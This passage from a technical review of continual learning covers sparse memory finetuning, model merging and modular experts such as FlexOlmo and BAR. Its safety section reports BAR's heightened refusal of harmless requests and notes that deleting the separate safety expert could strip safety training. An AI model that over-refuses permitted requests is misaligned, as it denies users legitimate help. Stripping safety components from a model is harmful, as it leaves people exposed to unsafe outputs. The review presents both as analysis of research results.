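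Context-dependent gating therefore needs a task label during use as well as training. An added system could infer the label, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes this as a difficult problem. Masse and colleagues also think this form of gating is unlikely to transfer knowledge between tasks, because it selects units at random rather than for what they can do.

### Letting the input select the units

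The input can also select the active units directly. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, built a network with 10,000 hidden units in which only the ten that respond most strongly to an image stay on. They pretrained it on ImageNet features from a separate, frozen network, then taught it the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time. At test time, it classified images among all ten classes without a task label.

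The sparse network reached 71% accuracy, compared with 21% for an ordinary network of the same size and 65% for one with elastic weight consolidation. Combining sparsity with elastic weight consolidation gave 86%, close to the 93% of a network trained on all ten classes together. As with gating, the weight penalty added protection that sparse activation alone did not.

Sparse networks forgot more when some units never ranked among the most active. Those units never learned, so new tasks had to overwrite the few that did. Bricken and colleagues therefore began pretraining with every unit active and gradually reduced the number of active units to ten.

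The other problem was the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Many optimisers use momentum, so they follow a running average of recent gradients. When a unit becomes inactive, its gradient is zero but the average is not, so its weights keep changing. With the usual momentum setting, only a tenth of a gradient's effect on the weights is immediate. The rest is spread over later steps, when the unit may be inactive.

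Adam makes this worse, as it does for the output weights of rare tokens, because it divides each step by the typical gradient size, which shrinks while a unit is inactive. With Adam's usual settings, the first step after a long inactive period can be about three times the normal size. Bricken and colleagues avoided both effects by using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum. They expected the same problem in any sparse model, including mixtures of experts.

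### Memory layers in a language model

Language models can apply the same principle through memory layers, which contain far more slots than a model has experts. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a memory of a million slots in place of one feed-forward layer. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trained numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query *q*, finds the keys that match it best, and adds up the corresponding values:

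$$y=\sum_{i\in I}s_i\,v_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{k_i\cdot q}}{\sum_{j\in I}e^{k_j\cdot q}}$$

Here *k* with the subscript *i* is the key of slot *i*, *v* is its value, and *I* is the set of the 32 best matches. The layer does this four times with different queries, so a token reads up to 128 slots, each of which acts as a very small expert. To avoid comparing each query with a million complete keys, the layer builds every key from two halves. About 1,000 first halves and 1,000 second halves give a million combinations, and the layer searches each set of halves separately.

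Sparse memory finetuning trains this model on new material one batch at a time:

1. The model processes the batch, and the training program counts how often it reads each slot. A batch of 64 texts with 64 tokens each produces about half a million reads.
2. The program scores each slot with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that finds words common in one document but rare in others.
3. It selects the *t* slots with the highest scores.
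4. A gradient step changes the values of those slots only. The other slots still contribute to the output, but their values, all the keys and the rest of the model stay fixed.

The score of slot *i* is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{d(i)+1}$$

where *c* is the number of times the batch reads the slot. *B* is a set of background batches drawn from ordinary web text, which stands in for the pretraining data, and *d* is the number of those batches that read the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches. Two slots illustrate the calculation:

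| Share of this batch's reads | Background batches that read the slot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 9 | 0.004 × log(1,001/10) = 0.018 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.02 × log(1,001/1,001) = 0 |

The batch reads the second slot five times as often, but every kind of text reads that slot often, so training does not update it. The program gathers the background counts once and needs no task labels or boundaries.

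In the main test, the models learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Each batch consisted of 64 paraphrases of a single fact, and sparse memory finetuning updated 500 slots per step. Lin and colleagues then tested the models on Natural Questions, a question set not used in the training. Scores fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, for about the same amount of new learning. In another test, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with 10,000 slots updated per step. Full fine-tuning and LoRA learned as much as the sparse method but again forgot more.

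### Why it matters which slots change

Reading few slots is not enough to prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot the model read for a batch, it learned about as much as when they updated only selected slots, but it forgot more. Some of the slots it read help with grammar or general knowledge, and the model may read them for text on any subject. Selecting 500 slots by number of reads alone also caused more forgetting than selecting them by TF-IDF, since the most-read slots include those general ones. With only 50 slots to update, the selection method mattered more, and selecting by reads also reduced learning.

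Forgetting increased when the background text came from the trivia questions themselves, because the scores no longer protected slots used for other kinds of text.

A fact seems to occupy few slots. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model read both when processing every paraphrase of a fact and when answering the question about it, and usually found between 100 and 500. They found 169 for the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp*, and updating 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

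The difference between 11% and 71% partly reflects the choice of optimiser. Lin and colleagues used the optimiser that worked best for each method, which was SGD for sparse memory finetuning and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, for full fine-tuning and LoRA. They report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW, but that SGD reduced its forgetting further.

SGD did not solve the problem for the other methods. Full fine-tuning with SGD could raise the score on the new facts from 0.36 to 0.65, but this reduced the score on Natural Questions from 0.14 to 0.01. The LoRA setting that learned the new facts best scored 0.58 on them and 0.09 on Natural Questions. The sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

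The memory model also started with a higher score on the held-out questions, because it had retained more knowledge from pretraining. Measuring relative losses accounts for the different starting points, but the models still differed in both architecture and update method. Tests within the memory model provide better evidence. When Lin and colleagues fully fine-tuned it, it forgot much more than when they updated only selected slots, so the architecture alone does not explain the result.

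### Adding memory to an existing model

Most existing models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers, which at first damaged the model. To restore its abilities, they trained only the memory layers on general conversations. They then trained selected memory slots on new material. The altered model learned trivia questions quickly and forgot less than the fully fine-tuned one.

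They also tried another score, based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, a further study by the same four researchers, calculate it approximately as

$$p_{\text{batch}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{batch}}(i)}{p_{\text{background}}(i)}$$

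where *p* is a slot's share of all reads. Unlike TF-IDF, this can select a general slot if the new batch reads it unusually often. Suppose the slot with 2% of the batch's reads normally receives 0.5%, and the one with 0.4% normally receives 0.001%. Their scores are 0.028 and 0.024, which reverses the ranking under TF-IDF.

In the April study by Goyal and colleagues, the TF-IDF score preserved more prior knowledge when the model learned from one set of questions, but the KL score worked better with another. In May, Gupta and colleagues trained the same model on 60,000 medical exam questions and measured forgetting with trivia questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text. They compared two designs, in which the memories either replaced the feed-forward layers or were added alongside them.

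| Method | Medical questions | Trivia questions | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory replaces layers, KL score | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Memory added, KL score | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Adding memory preserved the model's abilities far better than replacing layers. But among the versions that forgot little, the best gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning, and the version with TF-IDF learned almost nothing. Another version, which also trained how strongly each memory affected the model, gained 3.4 points but lost 3.3 on trivia. Some of the difference in forgetting may therefore reflect how much each method learned.

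Gupta and colleagues used AdamW for every method, so the choice of optimiser no longer gives one of them an advantage. But AdamW may have made the sparse method perform worse, because momentum can still change a slot selected a few steps earlier, even though their program sets the gradients of unselected slots to zero. They also caution that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the earlier training on conversations, which may explain why perplexity was better than in the original model.

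Sparse updates can still add up to widespread change over many steps. Each step updated at most 512 of the 16,384 slots in a layer, or about 3%, but the model trained for 11,250 steps. That is enough to select every slot about 350 times if the selections were spread evenly. Gupta and colleagues do not report how concentrated the selections were.

### General-purpose slots and skills in a larger model

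Tests on a much larger model show how a few widely used slots can cause interference. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in a memory table. The last two or three tokens of the text determine which of the table's 320 million rows the model reads. Wu trained three versions of the model to inflect words in seven languages, one language at a time, and tested them on words outside the training set. One version updated every memory row that the model read for the training examples, without ranking the rows. The other two used LoRA, either training one adapter throughout or merging a new adapter into the model after each language.

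| Result after all seven languages | Memory rows | One adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved, out of 128 (71 before training) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Programming problems solved, out of 64 (51 before training) | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| Average accuracy on the seven languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Average rise in loss on the six earlier languages | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

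Updating the memory changed the model's general abilities least, although the mathematics scores partly reflect whether the grading program could find the final answer. The model's activity on general mathematics problems also stopped changing after the first language, whereas it kept changing with a single adapter. But the model still forgot earlier languages as it learned new ones. Its loss on them rose as much as with a single adapter and about twice as much as with merged adapters.

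The seven languages together used only 0.21% of the table's rows, and each shared fewer than 5,000 rows with earlier languages. Counting shared rows understates the interference, because the shared rows included those for the chat format, which the model reads in every example. Wu attributes much of the interference to later languages rewriting these rows.

A sequel by Wu (2026), *Delta N-gram*, traced this kind of change to individual rows. It used a small trained network to write to the memory without backpropagation. On mathematics inputs, eight formatting rows that every example wrote to accounted for over 98% of the change in activity in the layer that reads the memory. Undoing the changes to those rows eliminated nearly all of this drift, along with the improvement in mathematics loss that they had produced.

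TF-IDF would protect such rows only if the background text contained the same formatting. Chat markers are rare in ordinary web text, so with that background the formula could rank formatting rows first, as if they held new knowledge. Lin and colleagues did not have this problem because their main test used plain statements.

The memory's results were uneven on the language tasks, which also required a skill, applying rules of inflection to new words. Just after learning Armenian, the model inflected 61 of 64 test words correctly, almost as many as with LoRA. It got only 13 right in Northern Sami, compared with 31 or 32 with LoRA, and 6 in Navajo, compared with 23. The gap may be due to the number of trained parameters rather than to sparse storage, because the LoRA adapters had 2.8 billion parameters, while training on each language changed only 8 to 24 million in the memory. The weak learning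 also makes the memory look more stable, because the model had little to forget.

Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, for which a model can often look up a document instead of changing its weights. They name coding and reasoning as the next step, because documents that supply a skill are harder to find. They also call for tests on larger models. Wu's model is about a hundred times the size of theirs, but Wu updated every row each task read, so the experiment did not test whether selecting slots by TF-IDF works at that scale.

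## Training modules separately and combining them

If one copy of a model trains on mathematics while another trains on code, neither can overwrite what the other learns. But each copy can still lose abilities the original model had. The developer then has to combine the copies into one model, although their parts have never worked together.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of the copies keeps the model at its original size. If *w*₀ is the original list of weights and *τ* with the subscript *i* is the change that training made in copy *i*, the merged model is

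$$w_{\text{merged}}=w_0+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

The two-weight model shows how averaging can fail. Training from (0, 0) on task A alone gives the weights (1, 1), and training from (0, 0) on task B alone gives (3, 0). Their average, (2, 0.5), outputs 2.5 on A instead of 2, and 2 on B instead of 3. Both outputs are wrong because the average includes only half the change each task needed, plus half the change meant for the other task.

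The problem grows as the copies move further apart. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five LoRA adapters separately, for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual tasks and refusing harmful requests. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 61.6% of school mathematics problems before any fine-tuning. With the average of the five adapters, each trained for a quarter of the steps it needed to reach its lowest loss on held-out data, the model solved 64.8%. When each adapter was trained for five times the steps it needed, the model solved only 20.3%.

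TIES, a merging method that drops the smallest weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, worked best with long training and reached 66.7%. The choice of method mattered even more for safety. Models merged by plain averaging, which keeps only a fifth of the safety adapter's change, refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests, while those merged with TIES refused up to 68.5%.

Some combinations of tasks fail with every merging method tested. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on a different language task. On a test of what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 78.9% to between 17% and 44% with all five methods. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, accuracy fell by at most 4 points with four of the five. Losses correlated strongly with how incompatible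 the models' internal activity was, but hardly at all with how much their weight changes conflicted. If two tasks need different activity in the same layer, a merged layer may suit neither, whichever method is used.

### Turning separate models into experts

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) averaged only part of each model. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and allowed every weight to change. The copies forgot a great deal. On a set of trivia questions, the original model scored 58.5%, the mathematics copy 37.1% and the code copy 29.9%.

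To combine them, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the feed-forward layers of the three copies and the original as experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. They averaged the remaining parameters, including those in the attention layers, and added a new router that chooses two experts for each token. They then trained the whole model for another 80 billion tokens on a mixture of all the data, including Llama-2's original pretraining data.

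| Model | Mathematics | Code | World knowledge | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| One ordinary model, same data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Separate models, predictions averaged | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 43.4 |
| MoE that starts with identical experts, same data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

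The combined model recovered the knowledge the separate copies had lost, but its last stage was mixed training with replay, which prevents forgetting in ordinary networks too. An MoE that used its whole budget for mixed training, with slightly more compute, averaged 47.3. The main benefit of separate training here was therefore efficiency, since the copies could train in parallel without exchanging updates.

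The last stage seems to have mostly fitted the parts together. In a shorter trial without load balancing, freezing the experts during this stage while the router and the averaged layers still adjusted left the average score almost unchanged (34.7 against 34.6). Without load balancing, the router hardly used the code expert.

### Training each expert beside the same frozen model

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the joint training stage so that organisations could contribute experts without sharing their data. Each contributor starts with the same public model and builds a version with two experts in every layer. One expert is a frozen copy of the public model's feed-forward layer, and the other starts as an identical copy but is trained on the contributor's data. Attention and all other shared layers stay frozen, so the contributor trains only the new expert and its row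 of router weights.

Every expert thus adapts to the same surroundings, and those surroundings are still there when the experts come together. This is co-adaptation with a fixed partner. The experts have still never competed with one another, because each router row has learned only when to prefer its own expert to the public one. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias *b* to each new expert's score, so that it outranks the public expert only if

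$$r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{public}}\cdot x$$

where *r* is an expert's router row and *x* is the token's activity. Suppose the public expert scores 1.0, the mathematics expert 1.3 and the news expert 1.1. With a bias of −0.2 on both new experts, mathematics still beats the public expert but news does not.

Shi and colleagues first tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter public model and experts for mathematics, code and educational text:

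| Model | Mathematics | Average of eight groups of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 50.4 | 42.5 |
| Average of all the models' weights | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| Experts trained without the frozen partner | 19.3 | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 51.5 | 46.7 |
| MoE trained on all data together, same compute | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| MoE trained on all data together, twice the compute | 53.4 | 51.5 |

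Without the frozen partner, the combined model lost most of its mathematical ability (fourth row). FlexOlmo also kept abilities that its experts lacked. For example, the code expert alone had fallen from 57.0 to 30.0 on MMLU, but the combined model scored 58.1.

Deleting the news expert from a larger version with eight experts made the model worse at writing news but left other tasks largely unaffected. The contributors' datasets determine each expert's subject in advance, whereas in EMO, Wang and colleagues let groups of experts form during pretraining.

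### BAR

FlexOlmo covers only the learning of new text. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the idea to post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Their method is called BAR, for Branch-Adapt-Route. They started with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety:

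1. For each subject, they build a model with two experts per layer. The anchor expert is a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward layer. The new expert starts from the same layer as it was before the chat training.
2. Each of these models goes through its own series of training stages.
3. They put the anchor and the four new experts into one model, and average any shared layers that have changed.
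4. They freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from every subject.

More of the shared layers can change at each successive training stage:

| Stage | Subjects | Shared layers that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, which continues pretraining on up to 50 billion tokens about the subject | Mathematics, code | None |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | All four | Embeddings and output layer |
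| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Mathematics, code | All |

Morrison and colleagues first tried to keep all the shared layers frozen, as FlexOlmo does. Tool use failed because it needs special tokens that mark function calls. The model had no useful weights for these tokens and could not learn any while its embeddings and output layer were frozen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above the untrained model's 19.6, but reached 46.4 once those layers could change. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward stayed flat until the shared layers could change too. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feed-forward layers can store, while post-training changes behaviour and so has to alter attention as well.

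Unfreezing these layers makes interference possible again, since every expert depends on them. In experiments by Han and colleagues, changes to the output layer alone caused much of the forgetting. Yet averaging the layers did little harm here. In mathematics, the expert scored 55.8 alone and the combined model scored 56.2, while scores in the other three subjects fell by less than a point each. The changes to attention were probably small, because the learning rate in reinforcement learning was 1,500 times lower than in mid-training. By contrast, averaging whole models after mid-training produced a model that could do almost nothing.

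BAR also relies on replay. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics expert on mathematics data alone, its chat score fell to 15.7, even with the frozen anchor beside it. Mixing in the general data from the chat model's fine-tuning raised the score to 40.9.

### How much of the gain comes from separation

The overall score is the average of seven categories, including knowledge and reasoning, which changed little except when whole models were averaged after mid-training.

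| Method | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Sequential post-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Weight averaging, no mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
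| Weight averaging after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Retraining on all subjects, no mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Retraining on all subjects with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

BAR beat sequential post-training by 3.8 points overall, and mathematics and code account for about two-thirds of that lead. But BAR's mathematics and code experts had mid-training, which the sequential model did not. In the two retrained models, adding mid-training raised mathematics by 7.2 points and code by 16.0. BAR led sequential training by 11.2 points in mathematics and 7.0 in code, so the extra training could explain much of the difference. Morrison and colleagues did not include a fairer test in which the sequential model had the same mid-training.

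Branch-Train-MiX had the same data, training stages and number of experts as BAR. BAR's advantage over it comes entirely from the code category. On the other six categories, Branch-Train-MiX averaged slightly higher.

Chat performance fell by about 10 points from the initial model, as much as with sequential training. The score for following precise instructions dropped from 77.8 to 66.0, and the score for open-ended conversation dropped from 20.0 to 11.4. These losses contradict the paper's claim that BAR adds subjects with "no degradation to existing domains". Each expert had already lost at least 6 points on chat before merging, so averaging the shared layers was not the main cause. Part of the reason may be that the new experts start from weights that never went through the chat model's reinforcement learning on following instructions. The frozen anchor still contains the old feed-forward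 weights, but the model blends its output with that of four other experts.

The average mathematics score also hides a loss on harder problems. As Morrison and colleagues added the other three experts, accuracy on competition problems fell from 40.0% to 31.6%, but accuracy on school problems rose from 75.8% to 80.8%, so the category average fell by less than two points.

The best evidence for modularity comes from replacing one expert at a time. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the combined model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9. The chat score rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13 points and changed the other categories by about a point at most. Each replacement required training only the new expert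 and the router.

However, the router does not isolate subjects well. BAR normally runs all five experts for every token. With four it scored 48.2 overall, but with three its mathematics score fell to 19.5, below the initial model's. A mathematics expert and the anchor scored 55.8 on their own, so a router that recognised mathematics should have needed only those two. Morrison and colleagues suggest that splitting the experts into smaller ones could make routing more flexible.

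### What happens to safety training

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests and then train it further on other skills. Morrison and colleagues argue that later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code damages this safety training, and that a separate safety expert avoids the problem. Their results only weakly support this argument. Sequential training ended with a safety score of 93.1, less than a point below BAR. Reinforcement learning raised the separate mathematics expert's safety score from 72.7 to 75.4 and lowered the code expert's from 77.3 to 75.3.

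Part of the safety score measures whether a model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The initial model answered all of these and the model retrained without mid-training answered 98.8%, but BAR answered 88.0%. BAR refused more of the harmful requests on most tests, so its higher safety average partly reflects a greater tendency to refuse.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a reason why reinforcement learning with checkable answers need not damage safety. In their simplified model, training changes the probability of each way of answering, *r*, according to

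$$p_{\text{new}}(r)\propto p_{\text{old}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

where *g* is the chance that this way of answering earns the reward, and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose half of a model's answers are safe. If safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often, training multiplies both by the same factor and the safe share stays at half. If safe ones succeed 70% of the time and unsafe ones 90%, the safe share falls to 12% when *β* is 0.1. A reward for correct arithmetic seldom favours unsafe answers. On five safety benchmarks, Cho and colleagues found that models kept or improved their safety after this kind of training on mathematics or code.

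*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on one subject after another resists forgetting, except when rewards conflict, as when one stage favours short answers and another favours detailed reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adds that some drift remains as the number of training environments grows. Some reinforcement learning with checkable answers shortens the model's reasoning, which can make it worse at mathematics. Training on human preferences can make it somewhat worse at following instructions.

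A separate expert makes safety training easier to update, and the combined model kept almost all of that expert's safety score (94.0 against 94.6). But a separate expert may also make safety training easier to remove. BAR scored 74.9 on safety before Morrison and colleagues added the safety expert, so someone with access to the weights could get a similar model by deleting that expert and retraining the router, without fine-tuning the rest of the model on harmful examples.

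### Larger models and a fixed anchor

BAR's model gets larger with each subject added. FlexOlmo's eight-expert model has 37 billion parameters, so each expert beyond the first adds about 4.3 billion. BAR uses the same underlying architecture, so its five-expert version should have roughly 24 billion, all used for every token. The sequential and retrained models in the comparison have 7 billion. BAR therefore needs over three times as much compute per token, and some of its advantage may come from its size.

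Smaller experts could limit this growth. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces most of FlexOlmo's full-size experts with low-rank adapters attached to the public expert, and each adapter can have a different rank. Ai2, which developed FlexOlmo and BAR, reports in *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) that the best version outperformed a model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Reasoning tasks needed higher ranks than factual ones.

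BAR's savings in training compute depend on keeping the same anchor. Suppose a developer adds ten subjects one at a time, and each takes one unit of compute to train. Retraining on all the subjects so far at each step takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, while BAR takes about ten, plus extra compute for the router and for running the anchor during training. But if the developer replaces the anchor with a better model, all ten experts need retraining because they have adapted to the old anchor's activity. Smaller experts take less compute to retrain, but they still depend on the anchor.

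Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of others, avoids both the growth in size and the need to fit separate weights together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialists separately and distilling them into a single model. That model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists. The developers chose this method to avoid the performance losses they associate with merging weights or mixing subjects in reinforcement learning. The specialists cannot overwrite one another, but the final model stores all their skills in shared weights, so a later update to one skill can still damage the rest.

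## What isolation costs and how it compares with other remedies

Giving tasks separate parameters makes a model bigger, as in progressive networks. The system also has to find the right module for each input, and what it learns in one module may never improve another. Several rival methods keep the network monolithic but need something else, such as old data or a reward.

### When nobody supplies the task label

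In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) compared twelve methods on image classification, with and without task labels. In the harder of two experiments, a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as ten tasks of ten classes. Its first layers had been pretrained on similar images and were kept frozen. The table gives final accuracy for some of the methods.

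| Method | Label given | Label not needed | Label to be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Penalty on changes to old outputs | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Separate networks | 76.8% | – | – |
| Separate generative model for each class | – | – | 46.8% |
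| Mixed training on all tasks | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

The ten separate networks shared one parameter budget, so they had no advantage in size. When the label was given, they did about as well as replay and elastic weight consolidation. Only two methods clearly beat them: the penalty on changed outputs, and a form of replay that uses extra parameters to generate its own data. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that small separate networks are the right baseline when the label is available. By that standard, beating ordinary sequential training is only weak evidence in a method's favor.

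When no task label is given, something has to guess the task to choose among separate networks. Suppose the right network answers correctly 76.8% of the time and the guesses are independent of its errors. Guessing the task correctly half the time would then give an overall accuracy of about 38%, roughly the same as replay. Guessing at random would give 7.7%, and matching mixed training would require guessing correctly 65% of the time.

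Elastic weight consolidation hardly helped when the network had to infer the task. The same happened with handwritten digits, where it scored 20.6% and ordinary training scored 19.9%, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten digits. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a penalty can preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while the network learns to tell 2 from 3, but does not let the network compare 1 with 2. Bricken and colleagues did get 65% from elastic weight consolidation without task labels on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but they started from much richer pretrained features.

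The best result without a label came from another kind of isolation, which trains a separate generative model for each class. Each model estimates how likely an image would be if it belonged to that class, and the system picks the class with the highest estimate. Learning a new class cannot overwrite the earlier models, and the system can compare classes that never appeared together in training. This method beat replay by 9 points without storing any images, but it used up to three times as many parameters.

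How much accuracy a system loses without task labels depends on how well it can recognise the task. On the text classification tasks in *CoDe-LoRA*, accuracy fell by only about a point when the system had to guess which adapter to use.

### Sharing that isolation blocks

A new task can use the features in frozen modules, but nothing the network learns later can improve those modules. Backward transfer (BWT) is therefore zero at best. In Ruiz-Garcia's addition network, learning the twos improved performance on the ones, and freezing the weights after the network had learned the ones would have prevented that gain.

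Reuse also requires choosing which old modules to use. A network with six layers and 100 candidate modules for each has 100⁶, or a trillion, possible paths. Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato narrowed the search in their 2021 paper *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*. Their system finds the earlier task whose features best separate the new classes. It then tries variants of that task's path in which new modules replace some of the upper layers, and keeps the variant that does best on held-out data. Similar tasks can share most of their modules, so the model grows more slowly than a collection of separate networks.

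They also designed task sequences to test particular kinds of transfer, and their method did well on them. In one sequence, the last task repeats the first with much less data, so a good learner should reuse the old path. In another, the last task repeats the first with much more data. The modular system can train a better path for the repeated task, but the frozen path for the original task does not change.

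*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compares continual learning methods with baselines that include ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each product configuration. It uses five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 configurations. Machines keep making the older configurations as new ones enter production, so a model has to learn about the new ones without getting worse on the rest. The continual learning methods predicted maintenance needs better than the baselines and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to them. That figure covers the baselines as a group, so it does not show how separate models alone compared. One likely disadvantage of a separate model is that it has little data when its configuration is new.

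### Running out of room and losing plasticity

Protecting parameters leaves less of a fixed-size network available for new tasks. PackNet, for example, had higher error on tasks added later. A network can also become worse at learning even when every weight is free to change, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

Dohare and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that networks trained on many tasks in a row can become worse at learning new ones. They trained networks on thousands of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two ImageNet classes apart. In one setup, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network without hidden layers. They tested the network on each task just after it had learned it, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower the score.

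A network can lose plasticity even when it keeps training on its old data. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a network trained on a growing dataset generalised worse than a fresh network trained on the same data. Progressive networks should largely avoid this because each new column starts with fresh weights.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of little-used hidden units during training. It rates each unit by its recent activity and the size of its outgoing weights. A reset unit gets new random input weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it does not immediately disturb the output. In their experiments, this preserved the network's ability to learn.

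Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the paper, believes that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The 2024 experiments do not establish this, because they measured new learning rather than retention. Continual backpropagation could even cause forgetting by resetting units that are inactive during the current task but needed for an old one.

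A method that Elsayed and Mahmood introduced in 2024 better supports Sutton's view. It protects useful weights by changing them less, and adds random changes to less useful ones so that they can learn again. But it estimates usefulness from current data, which can miss what an old task needs. Continual backpropagation also has a mixed record outside the original experiments. In tests on a game with constantly changing conditions, it improved little on standard reinforcement learning.

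### Replay and weight penalties

Replay has worked well in large-scale pretraining. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues raised the learning rate again for new data, lowered it gradually and mixed in some old data. Their models matched models retrained from scratch on all the data. Replaying 5% old data was enough for a switch from one English dataset to another, and they used 25% for a switch from English to German. They tested both switches on a 405-million-parameter model, but only the English one on a 10-billion-parameter model.

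*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a replay percentage depends on the model's previous training and the change in the data, as well as on the method. The later mixture-of-experts experiments by Thérien and colleagues used 40% replay for German.

If replay takes up 25% of a training run of 200 billion tokens, only 150 billion of them are new. Replay also requires enough old data. The 100 images per class that van de Ven and colleagues stored were a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set, yet replay without labels still ended 12 points below mixed training. With handwritten digits, 100 images per class were less than 2% of the data, and replay reached 88.8%, compared with 98.2% for mixed training.

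How a method uses the stored data also matters. Van de Ven and colleagues tested a method that uses stored images only to block updates that would raise the loss on them. Without labels, it reached 20.4% on CIFAR-100, while ordinary replay of the same images reached 37.6%. Preventing further forgetting of the old classes apparently helps less than continuing to train on them.

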